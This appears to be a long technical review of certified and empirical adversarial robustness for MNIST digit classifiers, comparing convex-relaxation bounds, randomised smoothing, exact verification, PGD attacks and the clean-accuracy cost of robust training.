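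The guarantee does not cover flipped pixels, where black becomes white or the reverse. A speck of dust can flip a pixel, and shifting a digit sideways by one pixel flips many along the edges of its strokes. Wong and Kolter give rotations, shifts and the patterned glasses that have fooled face-recognition software as examples of attacks that norm balls do not describe well. Adding a threshold layer in front of an ordinary network makes the provable robust error at ε = 0.3 equal to the clean error, but the network remains exactly as sensitive to flipped pixels as before.

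For one or two flips, a computer can try every combination of pixels. A digit has 784 neighbours that differ in one pixel and 306,936 that differ in two. The number rises to 80 million for three flips and about 2.4 trillion for five.

The convex relaxation can handle pixel flips if an ℓ1 ball replaces the ℓ∞ ball, since Wong and Kolter note that their bound also works for other norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, so an ℓ1 ball of radius $k$ contains every image with at most $k$ flips. In the bound, the term $\epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$ becomes $k$ times the largest absolute entry of $\hat\nu_1$. The ball also contains many grey images, so the bound may be looser than necessary for black-and-white ones.

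*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) applies a different approach, randomised smoothing, to pixel flips on binarised MNIST. The smoothed classifier flips each pixel with probability $p$, labels the result with an ordinary network, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label. Two digits that differ in one pixel produce similar collections of noisy images, so the frequency of each label can't differ much between the two.

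Suppose $p = 0.2$ and the network gives the label 7 to 95% of the noisy versions of a digit. Now flip one pixel of the digit. Noisy images in which that pixel has its old value used to make up 80% of the total and now make up 20%. Those with the new value have gone from 20% to 80%. In the worst case, the network gave the label 7 to all the images with the old value, which accounts for 80 of the 95 percentage points. The other 15 points come from images with the new value, which are now four times as common. The share of 7s after the flip is therefore at least

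$$0.20 + 0.15 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 0.80$$

This is more than half, so the smoothed classifier still outputs 7. With these settings, any original share above 87.5% certifies the digit against one flip. For more flips, the calculation sorts the noisy images by how many of the flipped pixels have their old values.

No better bound can be derived from the 95% alone, because this one is exact for some classifier. A particular network may still be more robust than the bound guarantees. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* compares the bound with an exhaustive search over one and two flips to measure how loose it is. It also finds that certificates based on random flips are consistently better than those based on normally distributed noise for the same classifier.

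These certificates have two drawbacks compared with Wong and Kolter's. The 95% is estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, so using smoothing to extend the 3.00% result to flipped pixels would require replacing the classifier.

Flipping every pixel with the same probability works poorly for digits. At a flip probability of 10%, a digit with 150 white pixels and 634 black ones would lose about 15 white pixels and gain about 63 white specks in the background. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) uses separate probabilities for the two directions, so that the noise can remove white pixels fairly often but add them rarely. It found that this was crucial for getting useful certificates on data that is mostly zeros.

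### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A certificate guarantees that the network gives every image in the ball the original label, which is assumed to be correct for all of them. But a perturbation within the ball may turn a 3 into an image that people read as a 5. The certified network will still classify that image as a 3, which is wrong by human standards. Jacobsen and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples.

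In the extreme case, a classifier that answers 1 for every image would have a certificate at every radius for every 1 in the test set. Its provable robust error would still be about 89%, because it misclassifies all the other digits even without perturbation. Ignoring differences between test images therefore raises the provable robust error, but ignoring real differences within a ball does not.

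A classifier that rounds its input has a milder form of the same weakness. For example, it cannot tell apart the two digits (a 1 and a 4) that become identical when rounded. Rounding turns a stroke with a brightness of 0.45 black, even though the stroke is plainly visible.

To create such images systematically, they took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. They then changed the test digit to resemble the other one as closely as the limit allowed. One version could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Another could change a few pixels by any amount, and its successful images had about 26 changed pixels on average.

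Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Their label differed from the original for 21% of the digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and for 55% of those with a few pixels changed by any amount. When at least 70% of the people had to agree on the new label, the shares fell to 14% and 48%.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, continued the study with a larger radius and with digits that one of them altered by hand in an image editor:

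| Largest change per pixel | Altered by | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the original MNIST test set at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with its guarantee, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but the assumption that changes of up to 0.4 leave the right answer unchanged did not hold.

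Robust training appears to make these errors more common. Among the digits that people relabelled at a radius of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 51%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on 16%. At a radius of 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. The comparison at 0.3 is weak, because people relabelled only about 20 digits, and the ordinary network in Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier study agreed with none of them. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several radii, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew.

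Such a network can still do well on the test set because MNIST digits have regularities that are easy to detect and that perturbations barely affect. For example, the number of pixels above ½ is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't affect this clue much, although the amount of ink has little to do with being an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits discourages this kind of shortcut. This training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

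A smaller radius would avoid the problem for any digit whose nearest image with a different correct label lies outside that radius, but the distance to that image varies from digit to digit. A distance measure that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would also help. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification problem itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

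Both studies of human labels started from the original grey digits, so the 21% doesn't carry over directly to binarised MNIST. Binarised digits have no grey pixels, so a perturbation of ε = 0.3 always leaves the original shape brighter than the rest of the image. But people don't round pixels to black or white, so they can see a false stroke with a brightness of 0.3 on a black background. They would probably relabel fewer than 21% of the binarised digits, though not necessarily none.

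With binarised digits, the right answer can also be defined as the label of the original image. If every genuine image is black and white, only one can be within 0.3 of any given input, and rounding the input's pixels recovers it. This definition suits someone who wants to know what the digit was before the tampering. The original label is then correct throughout the ball, whatever a person sees in the altered image, so a certificate guarantees the right answer for every input in the ball. If the network is meant to read digits as people do, the certificate guarantees the right answer only on the part of the ball where people would still give the original label.

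## Why proved and measured robustness differ

Ding and colleagues proved that one network classifies at least 97.0% of binarised test digits correctly throughout the perturbation ball. They measured 98.1% accuracy for another network under PGD attack. On the original digits, the proved accuracy was 62.3% and the measured accuracy 95.1%. Part of each gap arises because attacks tend to understate a network's exact robust error while proofs tend to overstate it. The rest arises because the two figures come from different networks.

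### From clean error to the dual bound

For a single network and a single choice of ball, five error rates always come in the same order:

$$\text{clean} \;\le\; \text{attack} \;\le\; \text{exact} \;\le\; \text{linear program} \;\le\; \text{dual bound}$$

The last two are both provable robust errors. The linear-program error is the share of images left without a certificate when a solver finds the true minimum of the relaxed problem, using the tightest ranges the relaxation allows for every hidden unit. The dual-bound error is the share left when Wong and Kolter's formula replaces the solver. Different images account for each increase:

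| Increase | Images that account for it |
|---|---|
| Clean to attack | PGD finds a misclassified neighbour of a correctly classified image |
| Attack to exact | A misclassified neighbour exists, but PGD misses it |
| Exact to linear program | The network is robust, but the triangles allow outputs that it can't produce |
| Linear program to dual bound | The linear program would certify the image, but the formula's multipliers are not good enough |

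Here are the figures for two MNIST networks trained against the dual bound, both at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter trained the convolutional one. Salman and colleagues trained the other, which has two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Error | Convolutional network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.80% | 4.09% |
| Attack (PGD) | 4.11% | 13.39% |
| Exact | 4.38% | 14.45% |
| Linear program | not given | 17.24% |
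| Dual bound | 5.82% | 18.32% |

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact figure for the convolutional network using the weights Wong and Kolter published. They list its clean error as 1.89%, not Wong and Kolter's 1.80%, and don't explain the difference of nine images, but their PGD error is the same 4.11%.

PGD found no adversarial example for 171 test images that the bound also failed to certify. The exact result showed that 144 of these images were robust and 27 were vulnerable. So for this network, the robust accuracy measured with PGD was much closer to the true value than the robust accuracy proved by the bound.

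Wong and Kolter also trained the same design in the ordinary way. Its clean error was 1.07%, but PGD raised the error to 81.68%, and the dual bound certified no images, giving a provable robust error of 100%. The exact robust error could be anywhere between 81.68% and 100%. Only the attack is informative here, because a bound this loose would also give 100% for a network that was robust at most images.

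### How integer variables remove the looseness

Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable unit a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1. For a unit with input $\hat z$ between $l$ and $u$, its output $z$ must satisfy

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le u\,\delta, \qquad z \le \hat z - l(1 - \delta)$$

If δ = 0, the third condition forces $z = 0$, and the second then requires $\hat z \le 0$. If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions force $z = \hat z$. Both cases agree exactly with the ReLU. If δ could also take fractional values, the permitted points would fill the whole triangle, so the exact and relaxed problems differ only in whether δ must be a whole number.

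A mixed integer program has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. A solver usually begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which gives the ordinary relaxation. If the result doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a switch δ and splits the problem into two smaller ones, with δ = 0 in one and δ = 1 in the other.

The two-pixel example with 0.2 subtracted from its margin needs one such split. The triangle relaxation gave a lowest margin of −0.1, which was inconclusive. The margin is $x_1 - x_2 - 0.2$ when the unit for $b$ is off and $0.8 - 2x_2$ when it is on, and both expressions are at least 0.2 on the ball. Every image in the ball belongs to one of these cases, so the network is robust there.

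Wong and Kolter's network has about 121 units per image that a perturbation could switch on or off. That is too many to try every combination, but a solver can abandon a branch as soon as the relaxation proves it safe. Tjeng and colleagues' solver needed no splits for more than 95% of test images. It solved about two linear programs per image on average, and at most 1,387. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, it solved 750 on average and at most 50,360.

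Much of the speed comes from finding tight ranges for the hidden units before the search begins. The solver first computes quick interval bounds, then solves linear programs only for units whose interval contains zero. It uses separate values of $l$ and $u$ for each unit. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced these with a symmetrical range, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

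Exact methods determine a network's error exactly only if they finish. Tjeng and colleagues stopped after 20 minutes per image, so they could only place the adversarially trained network's exact error between 4.21% and 7.21%. When a slower, free solver replaced the commercial one, even the error of Wong and Kolter's network could only be placed between 3.50% and 7.30%.

A change that makes the verifier's search easier can lower the provable error without making the network more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took a network trained with a semidefinite bound and set its smallest weights to zero, removing 80% of the weights in one layer and 25% in the other. The provable robust error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, but the share of images with a known adversarial example rose from 14.36% to 15.03%.

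### What PGD misses

The exact results also show how often PGD fails to find a misclassified image that exists. Tjeng and colleagues tested four networks of Wong and Kolter's design on the original digits, each at the radius used to train it. The table leaves out images that the network misclassified before any attack:

| Radius | Correctly classified but vulnerable images | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
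|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

PGD moves downhill from its starting point, so it finds an adversarial example only if it starts somewhere that leads to one. A large part of the ball usually does when the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, but only a small part does when that example is barely inside the ball. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD nearly always succeeded in the first case and did much worse in the second.

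Networks trained for a particular radius ε may have many adversarial examples near that radius, because training does not reward pushing them farther away. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside that radius, so that it appears robust under PGD but isn't.

### The limit of relaxing each unit separately

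Wong and Kolter's formula is faster but less precise than solving the relaxed problem exactly, so an exact solution might close most of the gap between proved robustness and robustness measured by attacks. Salman and colleagues tested this by solving every linear program exactly, which gives the best bound available to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, the same limit applies to the dual of the original problem, which uses the real ReLUs instead of the triangles. The best bound from this dual equals the best bound from the triangle relaxation.

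The experiment covered networks with ordinary training, adversarial training and training against the dual bound. On those without training against the bound, the gap between PGD and the dual bound remained large:

| Training | Radius | PGD | Exact | Linear program | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
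| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11% to 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |

Across all such networks in the experiment, the best possible linear program closed between 3% and 36% of the gap. At a radius of 0.03, for instance, it left 10.04% of images uncertified, although the exact error was at most 5.78%.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which each method could certify an image. They used ten test images because the calculation was slow. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training on MNIST, PGD's estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For networks trained against the bound, the ratio was below 1.5.

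Salman and colleagues' conclusion that the optimal relaxation helps little holds less well for networks trained against the bound at large radii, where the dual formula can cause most of the looseness. For the small network at ε = 0.3, the linear program gave 60.17%, close to PGD's 57.29%. Salman and colleagues consider the linear program's improvement less useful here because such a network is so inaccurate.

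### What newer verifiers have changed

Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines fast bounds similar to Wong and Kolter's with the splitting that exact solvers use. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual form, which relaxes each unstable unit and then splits on whether selected units are on or off. Each split makes one more unit linear, which removes its triangle and tightens the relaxation. Wong and Kolter fixed the slope of each triangle's lower line at $u/(u-l)$, but these verifiers can adjust it to tighten the dual bound.

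Splitting the ball pixel by pixel works badly for images, because halving the range of all 784 pixels would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. Splitting on units can also produce exponentially many cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers therefore depend heavily on rules for choosing splits and discarding branches early.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses each split to narrow the ranges of the input pixels. Suppose a unit in the two-pixel example has input $x_1 + x_2 - 1.3$. It is on only when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.3$. Since $x_2$ is at most 0.3, $x_1$ must be at least 1.0, and since $x_1$ is at most 1.3, $x_2$ must be at least 0. The part of the ball where the unit is on therefore fits in a square with a quarter of the original area, and the smaller pixel ranges give tighter bounds on all the other units.

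Recomputing all those bounds can take ten seconds for each branch of a medium-sized network. Zhou and colleagues save the linear formulas from the first pass and evaluate them on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. Their slower method uses the new constraint without enclosing the remaining region in a box, and improves one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver that they had stopped early. In some cases, the two methods reduced the number of branches by 96%.

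Their code is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025), which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the regular track. Given enough time, a verifier of this kind can either prove that an image is robust or find an adversarial example, so Salman and colleagues' barrier doesn't apply to it. The remaining obstacle is the number of branches it has to check.

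Multi-neuron relaxations take a different route and constrain several units together. In the two-pixel example, the triangle for $b$ allows an output of 0.3 whatever the value of $a$. But every image in the ball satisfies

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b) \;\le\; \frac{a + b}{2} - 0.2$$

The right-hand side is $x_1 - 0.7$, which is never negative on the ball. Because $x_2$ is at most 0.3, it is also never less than $b = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Adding this one inequality to the linear program raises the lowest margin from 0.1 to the exact value of 0.4, without any splitting.

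Multi-neuron relaxations can handle functions that the triangle relaxation cannot. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* shows that every piecewise-linear function of one variable can be written as a one-layer network that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly. The triangle relaxation can also do this when the function is convex.

Multi-neuron relaxations can also be inexact. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that even the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer is not always exact. In their example, the first layer has two outputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not the midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for every output the first layer can produce. However, any convex set that contains (2,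 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the result is 0.

The relaxation error can be arbitrarily large, and relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues show two ways to recover exact answers: splitting the input region into convex pieces, or adding units to the network that leave its outputs unchanged. No relaxation that treats units one at a time can always be made exact by adding units.

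An improvement that takes less computation is to run several incomplete verifiers, since an image is certified if any one of them succeeds. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on an MNIST network trained with a semidefinite bound. A semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of images in 156 minutes. Running a linear verifier first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images certified 36% in 72 minutes. No verifier could have certified more than 48%. In theory the semidefinite verifier alone should have certified as many images as the two together, but its solver often failed to converge.

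### Comparing different networks

All these methods narrow the gap between proved and measured robustness for one network, so they can't explain a difference between a bound on one network and an attack on another.

On binarised MNIST, the proved accuracy of 97.0% is for a network trained against the dual bound, while the measured accuracy of 98.1% is for a different network trained on PGD's adversarial examples. The certified network's clean accuracy is 97.65%, and its accuracy under attack cannot be higher than that, so its proved and measured accuracy can differ by at most 0.65 percentage points. At least 0.45 of the 1.1 points between the published figures must therefore come from comparing two different networks.

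The adversarially trained network is larger, but size explains little of the difference. Ding and colleagues also trained a half-width version with 16 and 32 channels, like the certified network. Its accuracy under PGD was 98.0% on the binarised digits and 95.2% on the originals, practically the same as the full-sized network's.

On the original digits, the difference between 62.3% and 95.1% is 32.8 points. Ding and colleagues report no attack on their certified network, but Tjeng and colleagues trained the same design against the dual bound at the same radius, with smaller batches and twice as many epochs. Their results make it possible to divide up the gap approximately:

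| Network at ε = 0.3 | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, adversarial training | PGD | 4.9% |
| Tjeng and colleagues, trained against the bound | PGD | 22.70% |
| Tjeng and colleagues, trained against the bound | Exact | 25.79% |
| Tjeng and colleagues, trained against the bound | Dual bound | 35.03% |
| Ding and colleagues, trained against the bound | Dual bound | 37.70% |

More than half the gap, 17.8 points, is between the first two rows, which use the same method on different networks. Adversarial examples that PGD misses account for 3.1 points, and the looseness of the bound accounts for 9.2. The remaining 2.7 points are the difference between two training runs with different settings. The 17.8 points may overstate the difference between the networks, because PGD could be missing more adversarial examples on the adversarially trained one. Even so, a perfect verifier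 would certify only 74.21% of the images on Tjeng and colleagues' network. Training against the bound made the network easier to certify, but the network also does worse under attack.

Bounds can rank two networks in the wrong order. Tjeng and colleagues tested a larger convolutional network, also trained against the dual bound at ε = 0.3. Its dual-bound error was 41.98%, compared with 35.03% for the small network, so it looked less robust. But its exact error was between 24.12% and 24.19%, slightly lower than the small network's 25.79%.

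Attacks can also fail to show which of two networks is more robust. At ε = 0.1, PGD gave almost identical errors for Wong and Kolter's network (4.11%) and the adversarially trained network of the same design (4.10%). The exact error is 4.38% for the first network and between 4.21% and 7.21% for the second, so either could be more robust.

### Perturbed pixels below 0 and above 1

The proof and the attack may also cover different sets of images. PGD normally keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, whereas Wong and Kolter's certificates also cover perturbed pixels outside that range. Ordinary image files don't contain such values, but covering them can raise the provable error.

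Tjeng and colleagues' exact results use the smaller set, with pixels between 0 and 1. On Wong and Kolter's network, the dual bound fails to certify 144 images that are robust over this set. Some of them may have misclassified neighbours with pixel values outside that range. If so, no valid method could certify those images over the larger set that the bound covers, and the relaxation was tighter than the comparison suggests.

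The choice of set can reverse the order of the two networks on binarised MNIST. When Ding and colleagues let PGD leave the normal pixel range, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell from 98.1% to 96.1%, which is below the certified network's 97.0%:

| Permitted pixel values | Certified network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 97.00% to 97.65% | at most 98.1% |
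| Anything within 0.3 of the original | 97.00% to 97.65%, if the bound was not confined | at most 96.1% |

With the larger set, the certified network is more robust by at least 0.9 points. With the smaller set, the adversarially trained network may be more robust by up to 1.1 points, or it may be less robust, because PGD gives only an upper limit on its accuracy.

The table includes the condition because Ding and colleagues don't say whether they confined the pixels when computing their bound. They say they followed Wong and Kolter, whose program has no such limit, so they seem more likely to have used the larger set. If they did confine the pixels, the 97.0% doesn't cover values outside the normal range.

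The bound could easily include the limit that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel would then range from 0 to 0.3, or 0.15 ± 0.15, and a white pixel from 0.7 to 1, or 0.85 ± 0.15. The dual bound works for any such box, so it could use these midpoints in place of the original image and a perturbation radius of 0.15 instead of 0.3. If the published bound left out the limit, adding it might bring the same network's provable error slightly below 3.00%, but never below its clean error of 2.35%.

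### Thresholds and hidden gradients

PGD may be especially unreliable on networks that have learned thresholds, because it can't move where the output is flat.

A flat part in a unit's response can be harmless for black-and-white pixels. If a unit ignores every value below 0.3, no permitted change to a black pixel affects it at ε = 0.3. The gradient is zero because an attacker has nothing to gain through this unit. The flat part becomes a problem when it ends inside the permitted range, as it often does with grey pixels.

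A hypothetical network takes 100 pixels as input and applies the threshold layer's ramp $s(t)$ to each one. The ramp rises from 0 at $t = 0.3$ to 1 at $t = 0.7$. The network's margin is 0.4 minus the average of the 100 results. In the original image every pixel is 0.2, so every result is 0 and the margin is 0.4. An attacker can raise every pixel to 0.5, where $s(t) = 0.5$. The margin is then −0.1 and the network misclassifies the image.

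PGD would not find this attack. If it starts from the original image, every gradient is zero and it never moves. If it starts from a random point, with each pixel somewhere between 0 and 0.5, about 40 of the 100 pixels begin on the slope. PGD raises those to 0.5 and leaves the others where they are. The average result is then about 0.2 and the margin is still 0.2, so PGD fails. It succeeds only if at least 81 pixels start on the slope, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{15}$.

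Restarting PGD doesn't help, and every run ends with a similar loss, even though an attack that increased every pixel without using the gradient would succeed at once. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts also ended with similar losses. Their networks may well resist other gradient-based attacks, but this example shows that consistent results can come from a search that always gets stuck in the same way.

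How much this affects the published figures is unclear. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained did contain thresholds, and adversarial training favours anything that makes PGD fail, whether or not the network is really robust. But Tjeng and colleagues found that the exact error of one adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1 was 9.74%, not far above PGD's 9.03%. No one has checked the 98.1% or the 95.1% in this way, and at ε = 0.3 the ball is larger, so thresholds are more likely to fall inside it.

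The dual bound avoids this problem because it uses the range of each unit's input over the whole ball, not the slope at one point. In the invented network, each pixel can reach the sloping part of the ramp, so the unit that starts the slope is unstable and stays in the calculation. The bound on the margin is −0.1, which is the exact minimum, so the image gets no certificate.

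## What the guarantee costs in clean accuracy

The certified network misclassifies 2.35% of the unperturbed binarised test digits, which is more than an ordinarily trained network does. Its users face this higher error rate even if nobody attacks the network.

### The size of the cost

Wong and Kolter trained a network for each of four datasets twice, once in the ordinary way and once against the dual bound. HAR contains smartphone motion readings labelled by activity, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The clean errors were:

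| Data | Radius | Ordinary training | Against the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% |

On MNIST the cost was 0.73 percentage points, but it rises steeply with the radius. Wong and colleagues later trained the same small network and a larger one, with about 12 times as many weights, on the original digits:

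| Network | Radius | Clean error | Provable robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| Large | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| Small | 0.3 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| Large | 0.3 | 12.61% | 45.66% |

At ε = 0.1, the large network was about as accurate on clean digits as Wong and Kolter's small network with ordinary training. At ε = 0.3, networks of both sizes misclassified more than one clean digit in eight. Training settings make some difference, since Tjeng and colleagues' results for the small design at this radius imply a clean error of 11.40%.

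The 2.35% error on binarised digits comes from the same small design at the same radius, so rounding the pixels removed most of the accuracy loss. The remaining loss is hard to measure because Ding and colleagues report no ordinarily trained network of that design. The closest comparisons are networks from their other experiments, which have pooling layers and more units. With ordinary training, these misclassified between 0.6% and 1.5% of the binarised digits, depending on their width. The 1.5% may be an unlucky run, because that network also failed to fit 0.4% of its training images, while wider and narrower ones fitted practically all of theirs. The certified network therefore loses roughly one to two percentage points of accuracy.

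Adversarial training did not clearly reduce clean accuracy on binarised digits. The full-sized network had a clean error of 1.1%, and the half-width version, with the same 16 and 32 channels as the certified network, had 1.2%. The two narrowest versions had 1.7% and 2.6%, so robust training can reduce a very small network's clean accuracy even without a relaxation.

### How the bound shrinks the weights

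The dual bound subtracts $\epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$ from the margin to allow for the perturbation. The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the score is $w^Tx + b$, the lowest margin in the ball is exactly

$$y(w^Tx + b) - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

An attacker moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so each weight reduces the worst-case margin by ε times its absolute value, however useful the pixel is. Giving a pixel weight raises the average worst-case margin only if the pixel's average agreement with the label is greater than ε.

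This condition is demanding for a black-and-white pixel. If black is −0.5 and white is +0.5, a pixel that matches the pattern for its class a fraction $q$ of the time has an average agreement with the label of $q - 0.5$. At ε = 0.3, a linear classifier therefore gains nothing, on average, from any pixel that matches less than 80% of the time, whereas an ordinary classifier can use every pixel that does better than chance.

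*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this cut-off in a linear classifier that distinguished 5s from 7s on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain level, and the sum of the absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69.

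In a network with one hidden layer, the same term becomes

$$\epsilon\lVert W_1^T D_2 W_2^T c\rVert_1$$

Wong and colleagues point out that this acts as a regulariser of strength ε, pushing the network towards smaller weights. Some regularisation discourages a network from memorising its training images, but they found that robust training typically applies too much. Many filters end up with all their weights at exactly zero, so much of the network's capacity goes unused, even in large networks. This fits their results at ε = 0.3, where the large network had a higher provable error than the small one.

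Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, tracked the weights of one layer while ε rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, as the provable error started to climb. With Zhang and colleagues' own method, which partly uses interval bounds, the weights kept growing and the provable error rose much less. They conjecture that Wong and colleagues' method over-regularises the network. One layer of one small MNIST network is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the filters that Wong and colleagues found to be zero.

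### Cascades

Wong and colleagues tried to recover the lost capacity by training several networks in sequence, which they call a cascade. The first network trains on all the images, and each later one trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, an image passes down the sequence until a network certifies its own prediction. The results on the original digits were:

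| Cascade of | Radius | Clean error | Provable robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 0.1 | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| Large networks | 0.1 | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| Small networks | 0.3 | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| Large networks | 0.3 | 35.24% | 41.62% |

For small networks at ε = 0.3, the cascade lowered the provable error by 9.5 percentage points and raised the clean error by 18.8. The single network classified 28.2% of the images correctly without certifying them. The cascade passes such images to later networks. The later networks were trained only on images that earlier ones did not certify, and they misclassify many of the images they receive. The cascade's clean and provable error rates are equal because every image it classifies correctly also has a certificate.

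These certificates are weaker than those for a single network. Suppose the first network certifies an image of a 7. It then labels every image in the ball around it as 7, but the cascade uses that label only if the first network can also certify the altered image it receives. At ε = 0.3 an attacker can usually prevent this by washing out the digit, as in the false-alarm attack on Wong and Kolter's test for suspicious images. The altered image then passes to the second network, whose answer the original certificate does not cover. The 33.64% is therefore not a guaranteed limit on what an attacker can do to the cascade.

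### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict in the data

The loss of clean accuracy might come from the data, if no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem where this is true. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The many weak inputs are each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If η is about 0.11, one weak input is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of 784 of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

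An attacker who can change each input by 2η can make the weak inputs look exactly as they would under the opposite label, but cannot flip the strong input because it is too large. The strong input is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so when the inputs disagree it must usually follow the weak ones. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look just like these, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong input gets 95% with or without the attack. This trade-off remains even with more data or better training.

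Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are much better separated than those in the constructed problem, where normally distributed noise can bring examples of the two classes arbitrarily close together. In MNIST, any two training digits from different classes differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel. For a test digit and a training digit from another class, the minimum is 0.812. Balls of radius 0.3 around two such digits therefore never overlap, because the digits would have to be within 0.6 of each other.

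Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, labelling each image by the nearest class gives perfect accuracy under every perturbation of size up to $r$. An image that moves by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other class.

Their measurements also show that binarising keeps these classes apart. If two pixel values differ by 0.737, one is below 0.5 and the other above, so rounding cannot make those two digits identical. Rounding also undoes any perturbation smaller than 0.5, so a classifier can match any clean accuracy achievable on binarised digits with equal robust accuracy. The data therefore do not force a loss of clean accuracy at ε = 0.3.

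The theorem is less helpful for the original digits, because constructing its classifier requires knowing every image that each class can contain. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on data that included the test images, and it reached 99.99% clean accuracy and 99.98% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. This suggests that a network can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but it doesn't show that a network can learn one from the training images alone.

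*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives an example in which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but no realistic amount of data would be enough to find it. The label is an arbitrary function of many binary inputs, and the sign of one further input also gives the label. A linear classifier can use the further input and be perfectly accurate. If an attacker can flip that input's sign, a robust classifier has to compute the arbitrary function, and examples give its values only for the combinations they contain. Binarised digits avoid this problem because an attacker at ε = 0.3 cannot flip any pixel.

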